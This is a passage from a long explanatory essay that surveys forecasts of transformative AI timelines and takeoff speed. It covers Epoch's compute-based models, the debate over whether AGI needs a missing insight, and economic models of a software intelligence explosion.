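An earlier version had given a median of 2036. Epoch later raised its estimates of how fast spending was growing and algorithms were improving, among other changes. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of the earlier version's inputs with other people's estimates. Inputs from experts in a forecasting tournament moved the median from 2036 to 2052, and inputs from superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, moved it to 2065.

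When asked directly in the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, but the model produced 53% when run with their own inputs. Much of their disagreement with Epoch was therefore probably about whether enough compute would produce such AI.

One could also accept Barnett's compute requirement but change the rest of the model. He initially suggested a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. A commenter entered both ends into Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044. Doubling the assumed returns to software research changed the date range to 2027 to 2033.

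### How AI pays for its own growth in GATE

In the Direct Approach, spending on AI follows a trend until it reaches a ceiling. In *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, spending depends on what AI is expected to earn. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing equipment and research to maximize the total value of consumption over time.

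Investment in AI buys more chips, better chips and better software. As in Davidson's model, progress in hardware and software depends on research effort and can get harder as the technology improves. Software improvements make every existing chip more useful, whereas hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

The planner then divides the effective compute between training and running AI. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running it supplies more digital workers. Up to a point, an AI can also make up for less training by thinking for longer. In one example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP can match one trained with 10^31 FLOP by using up to 100 times the usual computing power on a hard task. The digital workers raise output, and the planner invests part of the gain in more AI.

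Tasks that AI can't do yet hold this process back. GATE's default setting for that bottleneck is slightly stricter than Davidson's. In a standard production function with GATE's setting, unlimited AI labour in 30% of tasks could raise the total output of labour about 2.5-fold, if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. At 70% of tasks, the limit is about 21-fold. Even a 2.5-fold rise over five years would be growth of about 20% a year, which is high by historical standards.

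That helps to explain why growth accelerates so early in the model. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. Epoch AI gave the overall range of growth as 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. It also found that, even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

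None of this requires a jump in capability, and by Christiano's test it also looks like a slow takeoff. Four years of 23% annual growth would more than double world output, but even 20 times the usual growth rate, or 60% a year, would not double it in a single year.

### What slows the model down

The dates in GATE's default run are not believable. The economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. The model's planner invests that much because it foresees AI eventually doing all the work of the world's workers, who earn around $50 trillion a year.

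Real investors don't know that, so Potlogea and Ho added an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research. The second change alone barely affected the first year's investment, but the two together cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than actual investment.

They also assumed that workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, which is about as fast as any East Asian economy grew in the twentieth century. The bottleneck between tasks mattered less than they had expected. Even with much stricter settings, growth usually still accelerated greatly in the first five years.

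The strength of this result depends on the assumption that enough compute will eventually automate any task, and none of those changes alters that assumption. The model also leaves out robots, data shortages and adoption delays, all of which could slow growth. It leaves out progress in other technologies too, which could speed it up, and it can't produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms, without absurdly fast economic growth. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. They are more useful as evidence that smooth automation can cause very fast growth than as evidence about when it will.

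### One view of progress, two sets of dates

The people who built these models had very different timelines. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043 and a less than 20% chance of a hard takeoff, in which one AI system quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. His colleague Ege Erdil, who later started the GATE project, took part in the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* with Cotra and Kokotajlo. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

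Barnett and Erdil argued about their dates at length in the Epoch AI podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. They asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, a lower bar than AGI. Barnett expected this in about 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35.

Barnett pointed out that AI had mastered games, then language, then much of mathematics. He thought perhaps only one or two large areas remained, such as carrying out long plans and combining text with images and sound. Erdil answered that those successes had come in a decade when training compute grew by nine orders of magnitude. Another three orders of magnitude by 2030 might be enough for only one more area, and he suspected several remained. He thought mathematical skill had improved much faster than common sense and planning. Barnett had seen AI agents get stuck in silly loops too, but he thought more reinforcement learning might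 fix this within years.

This disagreement alone could move the date by 20 years. Suppose each new area takes three more orders of magnitude of compute, and developers add three every five years. A forecaster who thinks two areas remain would expect AI to master them all in 10 years, while one who thinks six remain would expect it to take 30. Both could draw the same smooth curve for compute and agree on what each increase achieves, because the curve doesn't show how many areas are left. Someone who expects continuous progress can therefore have a short timeline or a long one.

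Tamay Besiroglu designed the Direct Approach with Barnett, and its interactive model gave a median of 2029. Yet the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* introduces him and Erdil as having timelines of 2045 or later. They also expected the economy to eventually double every year or two, so their long timelines did not come from expecting AI to have little effect. By then, both had left Epoch to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

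### Erdil's case for two decades

By April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within 10. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) began by estimating that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work that could be done remotely, and asking when AI revenue might reach that level.

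He used the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia as the best available trend. Growing from roughly $150 billion a year to $20 trillion takes about seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year, which is close to Erdil's own figure of seven to eight. But he expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, all seven then take about 26 years. Nvidia's revenue had been rising in a straight line since early 2023, by about $80 billion a year, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil thought that estimate far too pessimistic.

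He cited the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it had doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil also expected AI to need a lot of computing power to do people's jobs. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in longer research tasks. He therefore guessed that automating all remote work would take at least as much computing power as the brains now doing it. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, which he estimated was equal to only four million brains. If chips kept improving at their usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains in 20 years.

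He supported this by observing that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, close to world output per person. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, although models had become much more capable.

The case depends heavily on a slowdown that had not clearly arrived by late 2026. In April 2025, Erdil put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year. This growth makes the 30% that Erdil gave to the faster path look low, although eighteen months of fast growth don't refute a forecast about the next twenty years, and both companies' growth had begun to slow.

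His estimate of computing needs also looks less secure. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, and that planned data centres could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. This suggests that computing power may stop being the main obstacle to automating remote work well before 2045. It doesn't show that such automation is imminent, because an agent may not be able to do a whole job.

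### Research or ordinary work

Barnett and Erdil disagreed about when AI would change the world but agreed about how. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue against the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards.

They estimated that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

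They also expected research to be hard to automate. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six required just abstract reasoning. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They thought that by the time AI could do all of this, it would have taken over many more routine jobs. The public would therefore see waves of automation long before AI transformed science, and takeoff would be spread across the economy instead of starting inside one company.

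Evidence from ordinary work fits that picture so far. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was improving across many tasks at once. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The paper projected that by 2030 AI would do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time.

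One critic of Barnett's earlier article had objected that automating AI research is different from automating the whole economy, and that superintelligence could arrive before the whole economy is automated. This is a serious problem for the argument. Unlike medical scientists, who need laboratories, AI researchers work mostly on computers. An AI company also has reasons to automate its research first, even if research is a small part of the economy. And past research made a modest contribution with a limited number of human researchers, which is weak evidence about what millions of artificial ones would do.

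Barnett and Erdil's main answer was that AI research also needs experiments, which use scarce computing power. Extra researchers would soon run short of computing power unless AI also sped up chip production. They admitted that nobody had a good estimate of how much this would matter. Barnett was pressed on superintelligence in a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. He agreed that AI would eventually match or exceed people at virtually everything, but didn't see why that would make research the main source of its value.

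The reply is reasonable as a claim about economic value. It is less helpful for forecasting takeoff, because something that produces a small share of AI's value could still determine how fast AI improves.

### Epoch's forecasts in 2026

The 2026 forecasting work listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* covers parts of the problem and doesn't offer a new date for AGI. In July, for example, Phil Trammell argued that millions of virtual researchers might still make limited progress, because it is hard to divide their work and combine the results. Epoch's newsletter publishes individual authors' opinions, so it doesn't settle the disagreement for the organisation either.

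FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) compares forecasts from prominent researchers, including Erdil and Besiroglu. Between 2023 and 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier, but Besiroglu moved his later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, although Erdil's and Besiroglu's dates were still the furthest away.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), an Epoch researcher estimated when AI would do several of his own work tasks well enough for him to use the results. These included rebuilding the website that lets people experiment with GATE. For one task, he gave a 50% chance by the middle of 2028. He did not expect to lose his job by early 2029.

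## The case that an insight is still missing (2025)

Epoch's forecasters disagreed about dates, but they expected that enough computing power would produce AGI without any single great insight. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks such an insight is still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever extra training or tools developers give them. He expects a small group using very little computing power to build a different kind of AI that reaches superintelligence abruptly.

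Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence. He didn't argue against this view because, as he had explained in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), spreading ideas about what language models lack might help somebody build AGI sooner. His most important premise therefore has no public defence, though he expected events to settle it "quite soon". He did offer a test of what AI was missing, which was to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. No existing system could do this.

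### One brain design, many professions

Byrnes's evidence that a better learning method exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and none has led to a practically useful simulation. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

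Byrnes thinks most people underestimate what such an AI could do. Many economists expect people to adapt AI to each new industry, and many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do the adapting. Byrnes thinks neither will be necessary, because the AI could learn new work itself, as people do. A person who takes up industrial design doesn't need a new kind of brain, and someone given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours.

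The brain proves that some algorithm can do all this, but not that the algorithm is very different from deep learning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that several newer designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The commenter also cited the researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already worked out a lot about how the cortex works.

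Byrnes guessed that about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AGI and run it at human speed. He put the training compute at less than a thousandth of what the language models of 2022 used. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so his figure is at most 2 × 10^22, or about a fifteenth of what GPT-3 used. Davidson, who assumed the algorithms of 2020, had a central estimate for AGI almost fourteen orders of magnitude higher, and the missing idea would have to account for the whole difference.

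### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes thinks the new method will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He reads the scenario *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress.

These two figures lead to a fast takeoff in different ways. In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the remaining work is a million person-years, finishing it in two years would take the equivalent of 500,000 researchers, and AI would have to supply most of them. If it is 30 person-years, 15 people can finish it in two years. Byrnes's takeoff is sharp because little work remains, so it doesn't need AI to speed up research. He expects self-improvement too, but thinks it would only shorten an already short period.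 Yudkowsky had put much more weight on AI's ability to do AI research.

He expects so little work because he thinks the new AI wouldn't learn mainly by imitation. Language models become useful quickly by copying human text, but he thinks human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive, and whatever got it to human level would also take it further. Byrnes compares this to the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language with its own grammar without being taught one. He doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

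The new method would also have to outperform language models, which are already capable, before many people noticed it. Until then, it would be an obscure branch of research with little revenue. Its developers would need little money for chips, and they could achieve more by improving the system than by selling it. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, without the four-year doubling of output that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

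He puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at zero to two years, counting from when the new method begins to look promising. Zero is possible because a single training run of a few weeks might pass both points. If language models reach Davidson's 20% mark first, the same events could count as a long takeoff on Davidson's measure.

### A sharp takeoff at an unknown date

This argument doesn't determine when somebody will find the missing method. Byrnes said "probably 5 to 25 years", which in 2025 meant 2030 to 2050, and added "who knows". He couldn't rule out 2030 because it had taken only five years to get from the first large language models to GPT-4, and a method that needs few chips could spread faster. Deep learning had been a backwater as recently as 2012. But important ideas can also go undiscovered for decades, so he couldn't rule out 2050 or later.

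Byrnes therefore keeps the older missing-insight argument's prediction of a sudden arrival but drops its early date. He allows for both short and long timelines and expects the same takeoff either way.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also thinks AGI needs new ideas, and he expects them to take longer. He and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and people mostly haven't discovered. His evidence was that language models did badly on truly novel tasks, needed far more data than people, and couldn't do things that a person with their knowledge would find easy.

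In 2023 he had given AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the following 45 years, and had put the median date at about 2075. He argued that compute was growing quickly but the number of people with original ideas about intelligence was not. Adding researchers also does little to speed up ideas that have to come one after another.

Benson-Tilsen didn't claim to know how many ideas were missing. He suggested modelling the date of AGI with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. This is the earlier toy model of insights, but with the number of insights uncertain. If two ideas are missing and each takes 31 years on average, the median wait is 52 years, and the chance of finding both within 10 to 15 years is 4% to 9%. Both results match his forecast. AGI could still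 arrive in two large jumps despite the long median wait.

Demski put about even odds on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. He agreed that language models were weak at novel work, but noted that developers had twice changed their training methods when simple scaling hit limits. Capability researchers can also keep trying after each failure. In the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, models had reached roughly GPT-2's level on about as much language as a child hears, so the need for huge amounts of data might not be fundamental either.

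Even someone who thinks AGI needs a new approach can expect AGI soon. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. Nine years had passed since the Transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. The rule therefore gives a 25% chance of another advance as large as the Transformer within three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five. It also gives a 39% chance that an advance as large as deep learning will take more than 25 years. The rule uses no facts about AI except these dates, but it shows that needing one more breakthrough is weak evidence for any particular date.

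One more relaxed commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that if language models fail, nothing suggests a better method will turn up within ten years, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for a long time. Someone replied that computing had only recently become cheap enough for the search. By a rough estimate, a human lifetime of processing takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. The person who replied still gave only a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if current progress stalled.

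### Why nobody has found it yet

An obvious objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that were possible years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a $1 million prize, even though the proof might turn out to be elegant.

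These examples show that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that AI is missing one, since companies were spending far more on the search in AI than anybody spent on suitcases. His argument that AI is missing an idea depends on the example of the brain.

### A weak version first

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a stronger objection in the comments. He expects developers to build a weaker version of any new method before the complete one, run it on huge clusters of chips and perhaps combine it with language models. He thinks somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

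Greenblatt also used AlphaZero to show that the human range can be wide. He estimated that tenfold more compute raised such programs by two to four standard deviations of human skill at Go, so going from a skilled player to well beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expected each tenfold increase to add less, about 1.2 standard deviations, when AI in general reaches the level of top experts. At that rate, covering the 5.5 standard deviations he assumed for Go would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

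His case for continuity rested on compute driving progress and on Christiano's point about weaker versions, not on language models reaching AGI. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gave about a 65% chance that language models will have essentially scaled up to it, and only about a 30% chance that they will scale to superintelligence. He expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, possibly a decade. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, but about a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI could fully automate AI research.

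Byrnes argued that once the new method worked, a gradual takeoff would need an obstacle that allowed impressive results but prevented superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of one, and he expected about 100,000 neuroscience papers to help researchers who got stuck. Greenblatt answered that inefficiency could be the obstacle. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain, and closing that gap could take a while.

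Another commenter argued that the brain's method probably combines many innovations, perhaps 20, each useful by itself because evolution works in small steps, so researchers might get a weak AGI from the first few and still have a lot to find. A reply compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually, but a copy of a modern one may not run at all if a part is missing. Researchers therefore may not have a gradual path to the brain's method, even though evolution did. Byrnes added that versions with missing parts would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so they wouldn't count as impressive.

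Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether learning from human text would help early versions. Greenblatt thought it would make them useful sooner and smooth the takeoff. Byrnes thought it would hold them back, just as a student learns less if she automatically repeats her teacher instead of asking what the words mean. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, by this comparison, language models would automate a lot of human work before the new method overtook people. He added that overtaking people would take a year or two and vast computing power, which is far from a superintelligence built on a few chips.

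Greenblatt's argument is stronger for the typical case, because Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is a guess about a method nobody has seen. But gradual progress in language models can't rule out Byrnes's scenario, since he expects that progress to continue until the new method appears. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argued that the common finding that language models' efficiency doubles every six to eight months mixes several different things, including small models learning from larger ones. He thinks any remaining steady progress comes from language models' reliance on data and compute, so a brain-like AI wouldn't share it.

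### AI systems might find it

If language models discover the new method themselves, the discovery becomes part of a longer acceleration in which AI does more and more AI research. Byrnes answered in 2025 that he expected language models to help only as much as other research tools, such as search engines and programming libraries. He added that even if they did make the discovery, he was more concerned about what would happen afterwards.

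The second answer defends his forecast of what follows the discovery, but not his rough date. AI good enough to invent a new kind of AI could bring the discovery forward by years. It would also already have changed the world enough that superintelligence would no longer arrive in one much like today's.

Events soon tested the first answer. In their 2025 debate, Demski wrote that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to spot. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 language models were making mathematical discoveries, many from generic prompts. In one case, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked the company's model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but Anthropic reported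 that the attempt led to a new related result. METR warned that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

Even so, the result weakens Byrnes's comparison of language models with search engines. The employee left the mathematical choices to Claude, which reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

It is uncertain whether success in mathematics would carry over to AI research. A computer can check every line of a proof, while a new learning algorithm may show its value only after a lot more work. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis writes that settling conjectures may not be worth much by itself, but that if language models can do conceptually new work in mathematics without limit, they may be able to do it in AI too and invent a successor to deep learning. Benson-Tilsen had also said in advance that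 he would be surprised and alarmed by a more demanding sign, mathematicians taking new concepts from language models and building theories on them.

### What Byrnes has said since

Byrnes kept his view in the year after his essay. In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, saying that he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". Chess programs keep getting better, he wrote, but they won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always remain bad at others that matter.

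Later that summer, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argued that LLMs' abilities still come mostly from copying people. In his made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of solving a task from 1 in 10^100 to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation doubles the chance about 322 times and reinforcement learning only about 10 times, although reinforcement learning is what makes the model useful.

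He read the mathematical results of that summer in the same way. Mathematicians could quickly understand the new proofs using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within three days of training. He still believed that people can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever".

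Byrnes admitted that he found it hard to use this belief to predict what future language models will do. That is a serious weakness, because he can accept almost any success in mathematics or programming as one more thing that language models happen to be good at. The company test is clearer. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, described much more modest experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. It concluded that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

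Forecasters who moved their dates earlier saw a similar divide. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author almost doubled his probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. But the rapid gains that prompted this change were in software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

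## Fast takeoff from automated AI research (2025 and 2026)

Byrnes expected a sudden takeoff because little work would be left once somebody found the missing method. Other forecasters thought a great deal of work was left, most of it of a familiar kind, but expected a sudden takeoff because AI would soon do that work much faster than people. Better algorithms would let the same chips do more research, which would produce better algorithms. This acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion if it sustains itself without extra chips or staff.

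AI was already helping to improve AI in 2025, but the effect was small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

### When each gain pays for the next

A slightly more general form of Davidson's 2023 equation has two exponents. S is again the efficiency of AI software, and E is the research effort each year:

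growth rate of S = c × E^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 52%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises. The constant c sets the overall pace.

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. E then rises in proportion to S, so:

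growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

Growth speeds up as software improves if a is greater than b, and slows down if a is smaller. The ratio a/b corresponds to r in Davidson's model, with the same threshold of 1. Suppose the first doubling of S takes a month:

| a | b | Ratio | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 months | 3.7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 months | 10 months |
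| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 14 months | 28 months |

In the first row, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 months. Software must have limits, so the equation has to fail before then. In the last row, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, but software still improves a thousandfold in 14 months. A ratio below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth but not a fast takeoff, because the pace also depends heavily on how quickly the first doubling comes.

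Thousands of small improvements can satisfy this condition as well as one great idea can. But the condition doesn't determine the date, so a forecaster with a short timeline also has to believe that AI will soon be able to do the research.

### Forethought's estimates

Davidson had by then joined Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that the ratio could well be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave the ratio a central value of 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

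They put about a 60% chance on AI making more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% on more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace. Both chips and software contributed to that pace, but all the progress in the explosion would come from software.

The first row of the table gives a similar result. Software efficiency has been doubling about every eight months, so an eightfold speed-up, the middle of their range, would shorten the first doubling to a month. If recent progress in effective compute is roughly tenfold a year, three years of progress equals ten doublings, which would take 7.5 months, and ten years equals about 33 doublings, which would take just over 13 months.

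The estimated range for the ratio is consistent with both an acceleration that soon fades and an extreme explosion. The estimate is also based on past research by humans, and AI systems might duplicate each other's work more or less than people do.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Barnett and Erdil object that research also needs computing power for experiments. This objection matters most if the number of chips is fixed, because millions of automated researchers might then spend most of their time waiting for results.

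How serious the objection is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can stand in for computing power. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same:

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output. Whitfill and Wu show that for any σ below 1, an explosion needs b to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition applies. If σ is exactly 1, a is multiplied by labour's share. In the example with a ratio of 1.2, a share of one half would reduce a from 0.6 to 0.3,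 which is below b, and growth would slow.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies can easily replace employees with computing power, they should have responded by using far more of it per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of 2.58 favours an intelligence explosion.

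A second version of the calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Realistic experiments have to grow along with the best models, and the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

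The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

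Proponents of the software explosion argument, including Davidson, reply that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, stop failing runs early and extrapolate from small models. If a researcher can predict a full-size result from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. This removes the compute bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at such predictions, because a fixed ability would raise the limit on research speed only once.

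Some ideas are hard to judge at small scale. For example, the Transformer's advantage over older networks appears to grow with size, so a single small test would understate it. A careful researcher could still notice the trend across several small tests. The dispute is therefore about how reliably small experiments predict large ones, which spending data can't be used to measure.

### Two estimates close to the threshold

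Tasks that only people can do may also limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per chip.

An explosion needs both to improve quickly. In his model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Conversely, if AI could do every task but the available chips supplied only as much labour as the existing staff, total output would only double.

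Tadepalli estimated separate ratios for capability and efficiency, with the same threshold of 1. For capability he used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every four to seven months. This gave a ratio of 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22), while earlier studies of algorithms gave 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

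The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing measurements of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about it. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, and including one would lower the figure.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AI progress was already speeding up AI research. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they roughly estimated the gain since the launch of coding agents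 at 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

They concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger. They also warned that AI might become rapidly better at optimising AI systems without improving as fast at most other valuable work. That would be a software intelligence explosion in a narrow sense, and it might barely affect the wider economy at first.

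### "AI 2027" and its successor

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, assigns dates to the stages of the loop. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes algorithmic progress five times as fast as it would be without AI. A superhuman AI researcher raises that multiple to 25 in August, and a superintelligent one raises it to 250 in November.

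These intervals are based on estimates of how long each step would take with human researchers alone, shortened to allow for the speed-up. A step that would take people four years takes about ten months at five times the pace and about two months at 25 times. The date of the first step is a separate estimate, based partly on extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. A reader could therefore move the whole sequence to 2032 without making the takeoff slower.

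In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced these separate forecasts with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence. In this model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments), and finally improves itself far beyond human level. Better taste alone can accelerate progress if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This resembles the contest between a and b, except that the researchers become better instead of more numerous. Better taste also reduces the number of experiments needed, which is one answer to the compute bottleneck.

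The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had brought his own median for that milestone forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

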